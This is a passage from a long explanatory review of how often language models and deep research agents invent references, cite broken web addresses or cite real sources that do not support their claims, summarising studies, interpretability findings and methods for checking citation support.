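False web addresses may arise in a similar way. Rao and colleagues suspect that deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a cited report, blend parts of the addresses they find into new ones that don't work. In their test, 13.3% of the addresses from Google's agent had probably never existed, compared with 3.5% from OpenAI's. They suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened, but they couldn't confirm either idea without access to the systems' internal design.

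### A preference for famous papers

Popularity also seems to affect which papers a model names. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) hid the sources cited in the introductions of 166 machine learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest a source for each citation. The real papers it suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the original sources. The difference remained after Algaba and colleagues allowed for the year, title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

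In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the abstracts and basic details of 10,000 papers from many fields and asked for suitable references. About 90% of the real works it named were among the 10% most cited in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share among the papers' actual references. Only 8.8% of the real works it named appeared in the reference list of the paper it was given, so GPT-4o was not simply reciting those lists from memory.

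Some of this preference could come from how it is measured. If a model gets the title of an obscure paper wrong, the reference matches nothing and drops out of the comparison, which leaves a larger share of famous papers. The machine learning study gives some support for this, because the sources originally cited tended to be less famous where GPT-4 invented a reference than where it named a real paper. But this can't explain all of the preference. In the larger study, Algaba and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's real references with an equal number of each paper's most-cited sources, and GPT-4o's were still more famous.

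Models may avoid inventing references partly by citing famous papers. In Naser's test, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano invented the smallest shares of their references, and the real papers they cited had median citation counts of over 1,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented the largest share, and the real papers it cited had a median citation count of 362. But the test covered only ten models, which is too few to establish a pattern, and the two GPT-5 models also gave fewer references than the others.

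The preference for well-known papers may weaken as models grow. *Galactica* (2022), a paper about an early language model for science, reports that larger versions of the model matched scientists' citation patterns more closely. That would make citations more varied, but models would also have to remember more obscure papers correctly.

A famous paper on the right topic may not support the particular temperature or dose it is cited for. A model that defaults to famous papers may therefore give fewer fabricated references but more unsupported citations. The two studies by Algaba and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because they measured whether the references exist and suit the topic, not whether they support a particular claim.

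### Procedures and sources recalled separately

When a user asks for a procedure and a source, a model may produce them separately. It would first reconstruct a typical method from the many texts describing similar ones, then cite a paper whose title suits the topic. GPT-3.5's battery recipe fits this explanation well, since it listed ordinary grinding and heating steps but cited a review article that contains no recipe. The explanation is still a conjecture, supported here only by indirect evidence.

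The layout of scientific papers may help explain these fabrications. A paper usually describes a method many pages before it lists its sources, and the full text of each source is in a separate document that the training data may not include. A model can therefore learn which papers scientists cite for a topic without learning what those papers contain.

In *Materials science in the era of large language models*, Lei, Docherty and Cooper (2024) argue that training makes a model likely to reproduce facts that many texts repeat, but also pulls its answers towards the average, which limits its recall of details. This is their opinion, not a test result. If they are right, a model's procedures should have sensible steps but unreliable quantities, because laboratories tend to agree on the steps and adjust the quantities to their own samples.

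In the larger of their two studies, Algaba and colleagues measured how closely the title of each reference matched the title and abstract of the paper that GPT-4o was finding references for. Invented references matched slightly better than real ones. We would expect this if GPT-4o builds an invented title from the words of the request, because a real paper's title describes that paper's own subject. GPT-4o did not have to write any procedures, so the result applies only to references.

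Naser found that models leave out references unless someone asks for them, which shows that they can write an answer without naming a source. They may still recall the answer and the source together when asked for both. A more direct test would be to change the model's internal representation of the source and see whether the procedure changes too. Researchers have already used this type of experiment to study the related question of how a model distinguishes names it knows from names it doesn't.

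### Signals of familiarity inside the model

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma 2, a family of small language models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many distinct signals, to look for signals that differed between known and unknown names.

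Researchers found one signal that responds mainly to known names and another that responds mainly to unknown ones. The film *12 Angry Men* activated the first, and the nonexistent "20 Angry Men" activated the second. "Michael Jordan" activated the known-name signal, but with one extra letter, "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name signal. The same two signals worked for all four kinds of name tested.

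Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these signals in the chat version of the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, while asking it about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name signal, the model declined to answer almost all of these questions, as well as one about a well-known basketball player. When they removed the signal from the model's weights, the model declined far less often than usual.

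Strengthening the known-name signal had a weaker effect, reducing refusals only slightly. In one example, Gemma 2 declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but made up an answer when the signal was stronger. The effects were smaller in two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

In these experiments, Ferrando and colleagues changed the signal and saw the model's behavior change, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. They also found that the unknown-name signal works partly through components of the model that look up facts linked to a name and pass them to the place where the answer begins. A stronger signal makes these components give less weight to the name. But the changes they made were about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, so the signals may matter less in everyday use.

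Ferrando and colleagues found both signals by studying the base model, before it had learned to decline questions, so post-training seems to use a distinction the model has already learned. But the model doesn't always use this distinction when it answers. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it still leaned towards "yes". In an older Gemma model, they found a separate signal of uncertainty that was stronger on average before wrong answers than before right ones. Given one wrong and one right answer chosen at random, this signal identifies the wrong one about 73% of the time.

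*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, but signals for known names can switch this refusal off, sometimes wrongly. Claude declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but began to hallucinate when the researchers added signals that suggested familiarity.

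A false alarm of this kind could help explain fabricated references. If an author's name or a topic is familiar enough to switch off the refusal, the model writes a title even if it doesn't know one. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that false references tend to name well-known researchers. But Ferrando and colleagues tested players, films, songs and cities, not papers. A reference combines several names, and their experiments don't show how a model responds when it recognizes the author but not the title.

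## How often do models invent references?

In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and tried to find all 636 works it cited. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and the newer GPT-4 18%, as Naser recounts. Rates in other tests from 2023 to 2025 ranged from 19.9% to 91.4%, according to Zhao and colleagues.

Those figures come from models that are now long out of date. Results from 2026 tests vary almost as widely, partly because researchers test different models, ask them for different things, and count different things as invented.

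### Ten models and four fields

Naser asked ten models, without web search, for references on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine and AI. For each topic, Naser asked for the most important papers and, separately, for significant advances from 2020 to 2025, making each request three times. Naser told the models to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers they were confident existed.

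Software then looked for each reference in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and scored the best match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The title's points depend on the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. A reference that scores at least 80 counts as real, and Naser calls the rest hallucinated.

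Suppose Lindqvist's article in the alum example is called "Cooling rate and crystal size in potassium alum". A chatbot gives the right author and year but writes "clarity" instead of "size". The two titles contain nine distinct words and share seven of them, so the reference scores 60 × 7/9 + 40 ≈ 87 and counts as real. If the chatbot also writes "potash" instead of "potassium", the titles share six of ten distinct words. The score drops to 76 and the reference counts as hallucinated, although a reader could probably still find the article. A reference with the right title and author but the wrong year scores 80 and passes.

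Naser also calculated the rates with a looser cut-off of 65 points.

| Model | Hallucinated, cut-off 80 | Hallucinated, cut-off 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
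| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All 69,557 references | 41.7% | 17.4% |

The looser cut-off probably gives a better estimate of how many of these references matched no real paper. Naser had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it judged 71 of them to be real. It also judged 8 of 75 lower-scoring references to be real. Only about 2.5% of all references resembled no known work, but that figure understates how many were invented, since an invented reference can easily share half its title with a real one.

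Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5-mini invented a much smaller share of its references than GPT-4o mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse than Haiku 3.5 even with the looser cut-off. The larger model did better in both pairs that Naser compared, Llama 4 Maverick with Scout and GPT-5-mini with nano. Models with published weights did about as well as those without.

With the cut-off at 80, the models invented 74.1% of references when asked for recent advances and 55.0% when asked for the most important papers. The overall figure of 41.7% is lower than both, so it must include other answers, most likely from a part of the test in which Naser gave the models lists of real papers and asked them to pick the best five. If so, the models invent references from memory more often than the table shows.

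Counting the real papers that models picked from the lists may also distort the ranking. GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 references and Llama 4 Scout gave 8,952. If both picked a similar number from the lists, those papers make up a much larger share of GPT-5-mini's total and lower its rate of invented references more.

Naser recommends spotting false references by checking whether the same ones come up repeatedly. Titles named by only one model matched a real paper 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles named by three or more models. When one model was asked three times, references that came up at least twice were real 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that came up once. It makes sense that invented titles vary more than remembered ones. But models choosing from the same list of real papers will also tend to agree, so these figures may be too optimistic.

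No model gave a reference in Naser's control condition, but the instructions told the models not to cite any papers or authors. The result therefore doesn't show how often they would give a reference unprompted.

Naser left out the largest models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, along with models designed to reason at length before answering. The rates therefore apply to small and mid-sized models from early 2026 or earlier.

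### Invented web addresses

Rao and colleagues tested systems that could search the web and that cited web pages instead of writing out full references. They count an address as broken if it returns an error or fails to connect, and they count a broken address as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine has no copy of the page. They don't count an address as broken if the page blocks automated visitors, because most such pages open normally in a browser.

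Ten systems answered the same set of 100 research questions. Two were deep research agents and eight were ordinary chatbot models with search.

| System | Broken addresses | Of all addresses, probably never existed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.9% | 4.8% |
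| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. These rates come from combined totals, and Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses. It cited 113 per question, so a typical report contained about 15 that probably never existed. OpenAI's agent cited 41 per question, of which one or two probably never existed, a smaller share than for six of the eight models with ordinary search.

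The last column also helps show where a system gets its addresses. About two-thirds of the broken links from OpenAI's agent led to pages that had once existed, which suggests that it found them through a slightly outdated search index. None of the broken addresses from the four GPT-4 models in the table had an archived copy, so these models may have been writing addresses from memory even with search available. However, each of them supplied only 300 to 400 addresses, so this evidence comes from at most a few dozen broken links per model.

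To compare academic fields, Rao and colleagues asked three newer models 2,177 expert-written questions. About 9.4% of the web addresses Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave were broken, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the three models, the rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The differences between fields could be larger within a single model, as with Claude, whose rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. These figures include real pages that have disappeared, so they are not rates of invention.

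Rao and colleagues describe their estimates of hallucinated addresses as lower bounds. That is doubtful, because the Wayback Machine has no copy of many real pages, and any of these that later disappeared would count as hallucinated. The researchers mention this but expect errors in the other direction to outweigh it. Their test also accepts any address that opens, whatever is on the page.

### A tool that checks links

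Programs can easily detect broken links, so Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, an 83-line program that a model can use while preparing its answer. It sorts links into those that work, those that have stopped working, those that probably never existed and those it can't classify. The model can then replace or remove the bad ones and check again.

Rao and colleagues tried it with three models on 435 of the expert questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used urlhealth to classify the links both before and after, so the starting rates aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier test.

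The improvement is large, but the final rates of broken links are probably slightly too low. The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses were likely hallucinated, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 0.6% broken. urlhealth couldn't classify about 20% of the final addresses from GPT-5.1 and Claude. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of unclassified addresses in a real browser, 11% were inaccessible. If that holds for these two models, around 2% of their addresses were inaccessible and missed by the tool.

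GPT-5.1 also cited far less when it had the tool, giving 11 links per question compared with 46 in the earlier test. Dropping doubtful links is reasonable, though a reader might have preferred working replacements.

The urlhealth tool depends on a model that can use it properly. In a preliminary trial, GPT-5-nano called the tool and then kept proposing addresses it had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. In the end, 7.5% of the model's addresses did not work.

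### Filling in one missing reference

A model asked for important papers can choose works it knows well. Finding a source for one particular sentence, as people writing papers often need to do, is much harder. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder task by removing one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asking models to supply it. The models came from eight developers, were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and had no web search.

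Topaz and colleagues searched four catalogues for each title and checked possible matches by hand. If no catalogue contained the title, they classed the reference as fabricated. This happened in 55.4% of 24,518 answers. The average is a poor guide to any particular model because the group included several very small ones. Ministral 3B, for example, fabricated references 98.4% of the time and never gave a real paper with a working identifier. Among the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%.

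Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of requests, largely because it refused 52.1% of them, with the explanation that it couldn't supply reliable details. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered and fabricated references 13.0% of the time. Which model did better depends on how much harm a false reference does compared with a missing one. For a published paper, a refusal is surely preferable to a false reference.

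The same Sonnet 4.5 answers could give an error rate of 13% or 80%, depending on how an error is defined. In 76.6% of its answers, the model named a real paper with a working identifier, but only 19.9% of its answers also had the correct journal, year and authors. Claude Opus 4.6 found real papers about as often and got every detail right in 54.6% of its answers, the best result of any model. GPT-5.5 got every detail right in 48.1%.

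Most of the wrong details were in the list of authors. When models named a real paper with a working identifier, they gave the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8% of the time, but a correct list of authors only 51.7% of the time. Typically, the model got the first author right and invented the others. Topaz and colleagues accepted "et al." in place of later names, so a model could have avoided many of these errors by naming only the first author.

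The choice of passages probably made the test harder than everyday use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was a fabricated one that had appeared in print. Some of those passages may contain claims for which few suitable papers exist.

These passages also helped test whether models learn false references from their training text. The models hardly ever repeated the published fabrications, which they might have done if they had learned them. The titles they generated bore little resemblance to the published ones, and the identifiers matched in only 0.1% of cases. This supports Tay's doubt that models pick up many false references from earlier papers.

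### Topics, instructions and web search

Models invent fewer references in fields that their training text covers well. In Naser's test, with the cut-off at 80, the rate was 26.6% for AI, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science and 50.1% for structural engineering. AI researchers post most of their papers online for free, and blogs and later papers discuss them at length. Structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals with fewer readers. Differences in title wording and catalogue coverage could also contribute, but Linardon's study found a similar contrast between well-known and less visible mental health conditions.

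A paper's age matters for a similar reason. Other authors have had decades to cite a classic, but a paper from last year may appear in the training text once or not at all. In Naser's test, asking for recent advances instead of the most important papers raised the rate of invented references by between 12 percentage points (GPT-5-mini) and 24 (Llama 4 Scout). A model without web search has no information about papers published after its training text ends, so when asked for the latest work it can only guess or decline.

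Requiring more references may make them less reliable. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write a total of 36 academic documents under different instructions. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. The sample is small, so this is suggestive at best, but it is consistent with the idea that a model instructed to cite something will often do so whether or not it can identify a suitable paper.

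Web search probably makes the largest difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested in two of these studies. Without search, only 34.6% of its answers in Topaz and colleagues' study gave a real paper with a working identifier. With search, only 4.2% of the web addresses it gave for Rao and colleagues' expert questions were broken. These figures aren't directly comparable, because finding any relevant web page is much easier than finding the right paper for one sentence, but the gap is so wide that search must account for a good part of it. Tay attributes almost all the fabricated references that audits have found in published papers to general-purpose chatbots that don't look anything up.

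### Are hallucinated references a thing of the past?

On 28 November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly digest of news about research and publishing, ran the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The headline most likely refers to *The shelf life of LLM findings*, a study by Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) that had appeared at the start of the month.

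Queen and Zou repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One of these findings, by Walters and Wilder, was that ChatGPT invented 55% of its references. Queen and Zou sent the same requests to recent models and report that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated citations, while some other models still invented them.

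Queen and Zou fitted a trend line for each finding, plotting the effect against model release date. They called a finding "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. Fabricated citations were among the 22 expired findings. If they measured this effect as the share of false citations, a fifth of the original 55% is 11%, so about one citation in nine could still be false. The label describes the trend across all the models, and Queen and Zou note that an expired effect can remain strong in individual ones. They classified hallucinations about niche subjects separately, as an effect that had weakened but not disappeared.

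Stephen Turner (2026), in a blog post also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads the results as showing that the best current models have a fabrication rate at or near zero, but adds that any rate above zero is too high. Turner's main complaint is that other research still makes general claims about AI based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, because peer review takes so long. That criticism applies to parts of the 2026 studies by Naser and by Rao and colleagues, which include GPT-4o or its smaller version.

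It applies less to Topaz and colleagues, whose paper came out in September and found fabricated references in 35.3% of answers from that year's models. Part of the disagreement with Queen and Zou may be due to a few months of progress, because the newest model in the biomedical test dates from May. The tasks in the two tests also differ. Walters and Wilder's requests let a model write a short review of a broad topic and cite any papers on it. A model can do well by citing famous papers, which models tend to do anyway. Topaz and colleagues' passages each need a source for one specific point, so a model has to recall an obscure paper, search for one or state that it has no source.

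The leading models now invent fewer references in response to ordinary requests. GPT-3.5 invented more than half of its references on broad topics, and its successors rarely invent any. Fabrication was much more common in tests up to May 2026 that asked for references for a specific biomedical claim, without web search. Even Claude Opus 4.8, which refused about half of the requests, fabricated one in five of the references it gave. Nobody has yet published the same test on models released since then.

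## How often does a real source lack what it is cited for?

In Jeong's audit of biomedical agents, citations of real papers that didn't support the claim far outnumbered citations of nonexistent papers. The unsupported ones are much harder to count, because a program can look up a DOI in a second, while checking whether a paper supports a claim takes several steps, each of which can go wrong.

### How a support check works

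The checker first splits the answer into claims that can be true or false separately. For example, "Slow cooling gives larger alum crystals, and filtering makes them clearer" contains two claims, and a source may support only one of them. The checker also removes sentences that need no citation, such as introductions.

The next step is to pair each claim with its citations, which is hard when one citation covers a whole paragraph. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool for peer reviewers that matches each citation to the words it supports and any neighboring sentences that rely on the same source. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule, under which a citation at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it. This rule may count a source as failing to support sentences it was not cited for.

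The checker then fetches the source and checks that it is the right document. RefVerifier searches several free collections and compares the title on the first page with the reference, but about 7% of the files it downloaded were still not the cited work.

Finally, a person or a language model compares the claim with the source. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) uses three grades: full support if the source backs everything in the claim, partial support if it backs some of it, and no support if it backs none of it. Even a true claim gets "no support" if the source doesn't contain it.

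When a claim has several citations, the judge should consider each source alone and then all of them together. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training deep research agents, does this. For example, if one source gives the year a company launched and another gives the amount it raised, together they support a sentence that states both facts, but neither supports it alone.

### Citation recall and citation precision

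Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. Suppose a chatbot's answer about alum crystals makes ten claims and gives twelve citations, and a checker finds the following.

| Number of claims | Citations for each | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Full support |
| 1 | 1 | No support |
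| 2 | 2 | Each source gives full support |
| 1 | 2 | One source gives full support, the other none |
| 1 | 2 | Each source supports half of the claim |
| 2 | 0 | Nothing to check |

Seven of the ten claims have full support, so recall is 70%. The seven include the claim whose two sources each cover half of it. A checker who judged each source separately would reject that claim and report 60%.

Eight of the twelve citations fully support their claim, two partly support it and two don't support it. If only full support counts, precision is 8/12, or 67%. Thakur and colleagues give half a point for partial support, which would make it 9/12, or 75%. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), another paper on training research agents, instructs its judge to accept a citation if the source supports some key points of the claim, which would make it 10/12, or 83%.

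A high score on one measure can hide a poor score on the other. A chatbot that cited a good source for one claim and left nine others without citations would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. Adding five irrelevant papers to every well-supported claim would sharply lower a chatbot's precision without changing its recall.

### Medical answers

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked seven models 800 common medical questions. They then used a system called SourceCheckup to check 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the answer. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

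These two figures for GPT-4o imply that the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers. If they were scattered at random, only about 17% (0.7⁵) of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but slightly more than half of all the answers were.

Four of the study's researchers describe an earlier version of it in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). They counted a statement as supported if any source in the same answer supported it, even if the model had cited that source for a different statement. Scores could have been lower if they had checked each statement only against its own citations. *DeepTRACE*, a method for auditing research agents, records separately which sources an answer cites for each statement and which sources support it, so it can show when a citation is misplaced.

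In the earlier version, GPT-4 judged the statements, and physicians reviewed hundreds of them. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the comparison favors GPT-4 because a consensus removes some individual mistakes. For example, two physicians who each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and err independently, agree with each other only 82% of the time.

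GPT-4 with web search did better on questions based on medical reference sites than on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Its sources fully supported only 30% of its answers to the Reddit questions. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, and cited a study that concluded the opposite.

Newer models still make many mistakes in medical references, though not all are of this kind. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarizes a preprint by Shin and colleagues, who had three models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Only 0.6% of the errors were pure fabrications.

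In 77% of the errors, the PubMed identifier belonged to a different article, which makes the entry a corrupted reference. The intended article may well have supported the claim, although Yesil Science presents the errors as a shift to real papers cited for claims they don't make. A support check that follows the identifier can't distinguish a wrong identifier from a source that doesn't support the claim, so some of the "wrong papers" in Jeong's audit may also be good sources with bad identifiers.

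### Deep research agents

Onweller and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm PwC tested 14 models as deep research agents on questions from a pool of 130. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim. A language model judged the last two. The table leaves out three models with published weights, which produced cited reports for at most 40% of the questions.

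| Model | Link works | Right topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
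| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

These citations almost always lead to a working page on the right topic, but for most of the models, the page supports the claim only about half the time. Newer models weren't reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored far below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

More searching made the citations worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. The share of citations that supported the facts they were cited for fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, which is plausible because a model combining many pages has more chances to credit a fact to the wrong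 page.

However, these scores are probably too low, because the judge fails any citation it is uncertain about and considers each source alone. If an agent cites three pages that each support a third of a sentence, all three citations fail. Agents that search more may also cite more pages per sentence, which could account for some of the decline.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured citation recall in the three open-source systems that ranked highest on a public leaderboard in May 2026, using sentences sampled from reports on 20 questions. Recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model.

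These low scores have different causes. In such a system, some agents search, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues traced each failed sentence back to the agent that introduced the error. In MS-Agent, most of the errors were lost or incomplete citations, and some citations pointed to the system's own internal notes. The information may have been correct, but a reader couldn't trace it. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly made up a precise statistic and attached it to a real source that didn't contain it. About 95% of the errors in its reports were fabrications, compared with 31% in AI-Q's.

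The agents made the fewest mistakes when they handled one document at a time. 3.8% of the excerpts that AI-Q took from single pages were faulty, but 70.8% of the sampled sentences in its researchers' notes, which combine several pages, contained an error. Differences between the models running each agent may explain some of this gap.

On a larger set of 50 questions, 87.6% of AI-Q's citations were useful (precision), but only 64.5% of the claims that needed support had enough of it (recall). Reporting only precision would have made the system look much more dependable.

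Work by van Dort and Heuss, described in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), offers some evidence about why a model attaches the wrong source. They traced what happens inside a model that writes from retrieved documents, and found that the decision to cite a passage is separable from whether the statement came from that passage. A model could therefore write a sentence from memory and then cite whichever retrieved passage seems to fit.

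### How reliable are the measurements?

Across the three models for which Jeong gives separate figures, one judge found that about 37% of the real citations fully supported the claims they were cited for, 47% partially supported them and 16% did not support them. The failure rate is therefore 16%, or 63% if partial support counts as failure.

Jeong's judges read only titles and abstracts, which may explain many of the partial verdicts. An abstract might report that a drug worked but leave the dose and length of treatment to the full text. A claim that includes those details would get a partial verdict even if the full paper contains them.

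Reading full papers solves this problem, but a checker can't always get them. RefVerifier found free full texts for 57.6% of 992 references. The share was 86% in computer science and physics, 52% in mathematics and 35% in biomedicine. Of the papers it couldn't get, more than half had no free copy anywhere. Support rates based on full texts therefore mainly describe papers that are free to read, which may not be typical.

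Long papers are also harder to search. Mocan and colleagues' tool returned the relevant evidence among its first three passages in 98% of tests on abstracts, but in only 68% of tests on full biomedical papers. If the tool can open 35% of biomedical papers and finds the evidence in 68% of those, it reaches the right passage for about a quarter of the references.

Even with the right passage, the verdict may be wrong. On 100 biomedical citations, GPT-5.6-terra, the language model behind RefVerifier, gave the correct verdict about 72% of the time when Mocan and colleagues supplied the evidence, and 59–64% of the time when it relied on passages the tool had found. These figures count partial support as support. In a similar test, counting partial support as no support cut the accuracy of the same verdicts from 72% to 32%.

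Human judges don't provide a firm standard either. Thakur and colleagues compared grades from GPT-4o and trained assessors on 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages, taken from answers to general web questions. GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same grade 56% of the time, compared with about 34% if they had assigned the same mix of grades at random. The assessors gave "no support" to 35% of the pairs, while GPT-4o gave it to only 18%, mostly because GPT-4o chose "partial support" instead.

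When another person judged a sample of the pairs on which GPT-4o and the original assessors disagreed, that person sided with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the original assessor in 31%. Some assessors had missed the evidence. For example, one marked "no support" for an answer's statement that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gave those ages. Others seem to have relied on their own knowledge of the topic when they approved statements.

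In a separate part of the study, the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The rise may come partly from assessors catching their own mistakes and partly from their deferring to GPT-4o's grade. The questions were also different, which may have affected agreement.

People can agree better than this if they have enough training and time. In Hirsch and colleagues' study, graduate students spent about ten minutes on each sentence and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.71. The automatic method matched their final label for 76% of 50 sentences.

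Judges who disagree about individual citations may still rank systems in a similar order, as GPT-4o and the human assessors did. Support rates are therefore more useful for comparing systems scored by the same judge than for estimating how often citations fail. AI-Q's lead over TrajectoryKit is too large to be an accident of judging, but the difference between 54.2% and 54.1% in Onweller and colleagues' table is negligible.

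### Are unsupported citations the bigger problem?

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies AI ethics and research integrity at Northwestern University, thinks the attention paid to nonexistent papers is misplaced. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), he calls a count of such references "low-hanging fruit" and says the "bigger and more important problem" is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete. He adds that researchers are far from being able to detect them.

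Hosseini's category is broader than unsupported citations. It would include a reference list that omits every study with an unwelcome result, which would go unnoticed if we only checked whether each cited source supports its claim. The results from Jeong and from Onweller and colleagues support his view on frequency, at least for models that can search. He is too pessimistic about detection, since tools such as RefVerifier already find some of these errors, though a person still has to check their results.

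It's less clear how much of the problem is new. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) estimated that 25.4% of uses of a source in medical journals were wrong, and 11.9% were seriously wrong. Baethge and Jergas's 2025 analysis gives a lower figure, 16.9%, probably because they cover different sets of studies. By either estimate, human authors were misusing sources at a rate close to that of some current models, but a model can produce a report with a hundred citations in minutes.

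### Checking a cited procedure

A single grade is too crude to describe how well a source supports a laboratory instruction. Suppose, in another invented example, that the chatbot cites Lindqvist's article on alum for this step: "Dissolve 30 g of alum in 150 ml of water at 60 °C, filter the solution, and cool it to 20 °C at 1 °C per hour." The checker should compare every quantity and action with the article.

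| In the chatbot's step | In Lindqvist's article | Result |
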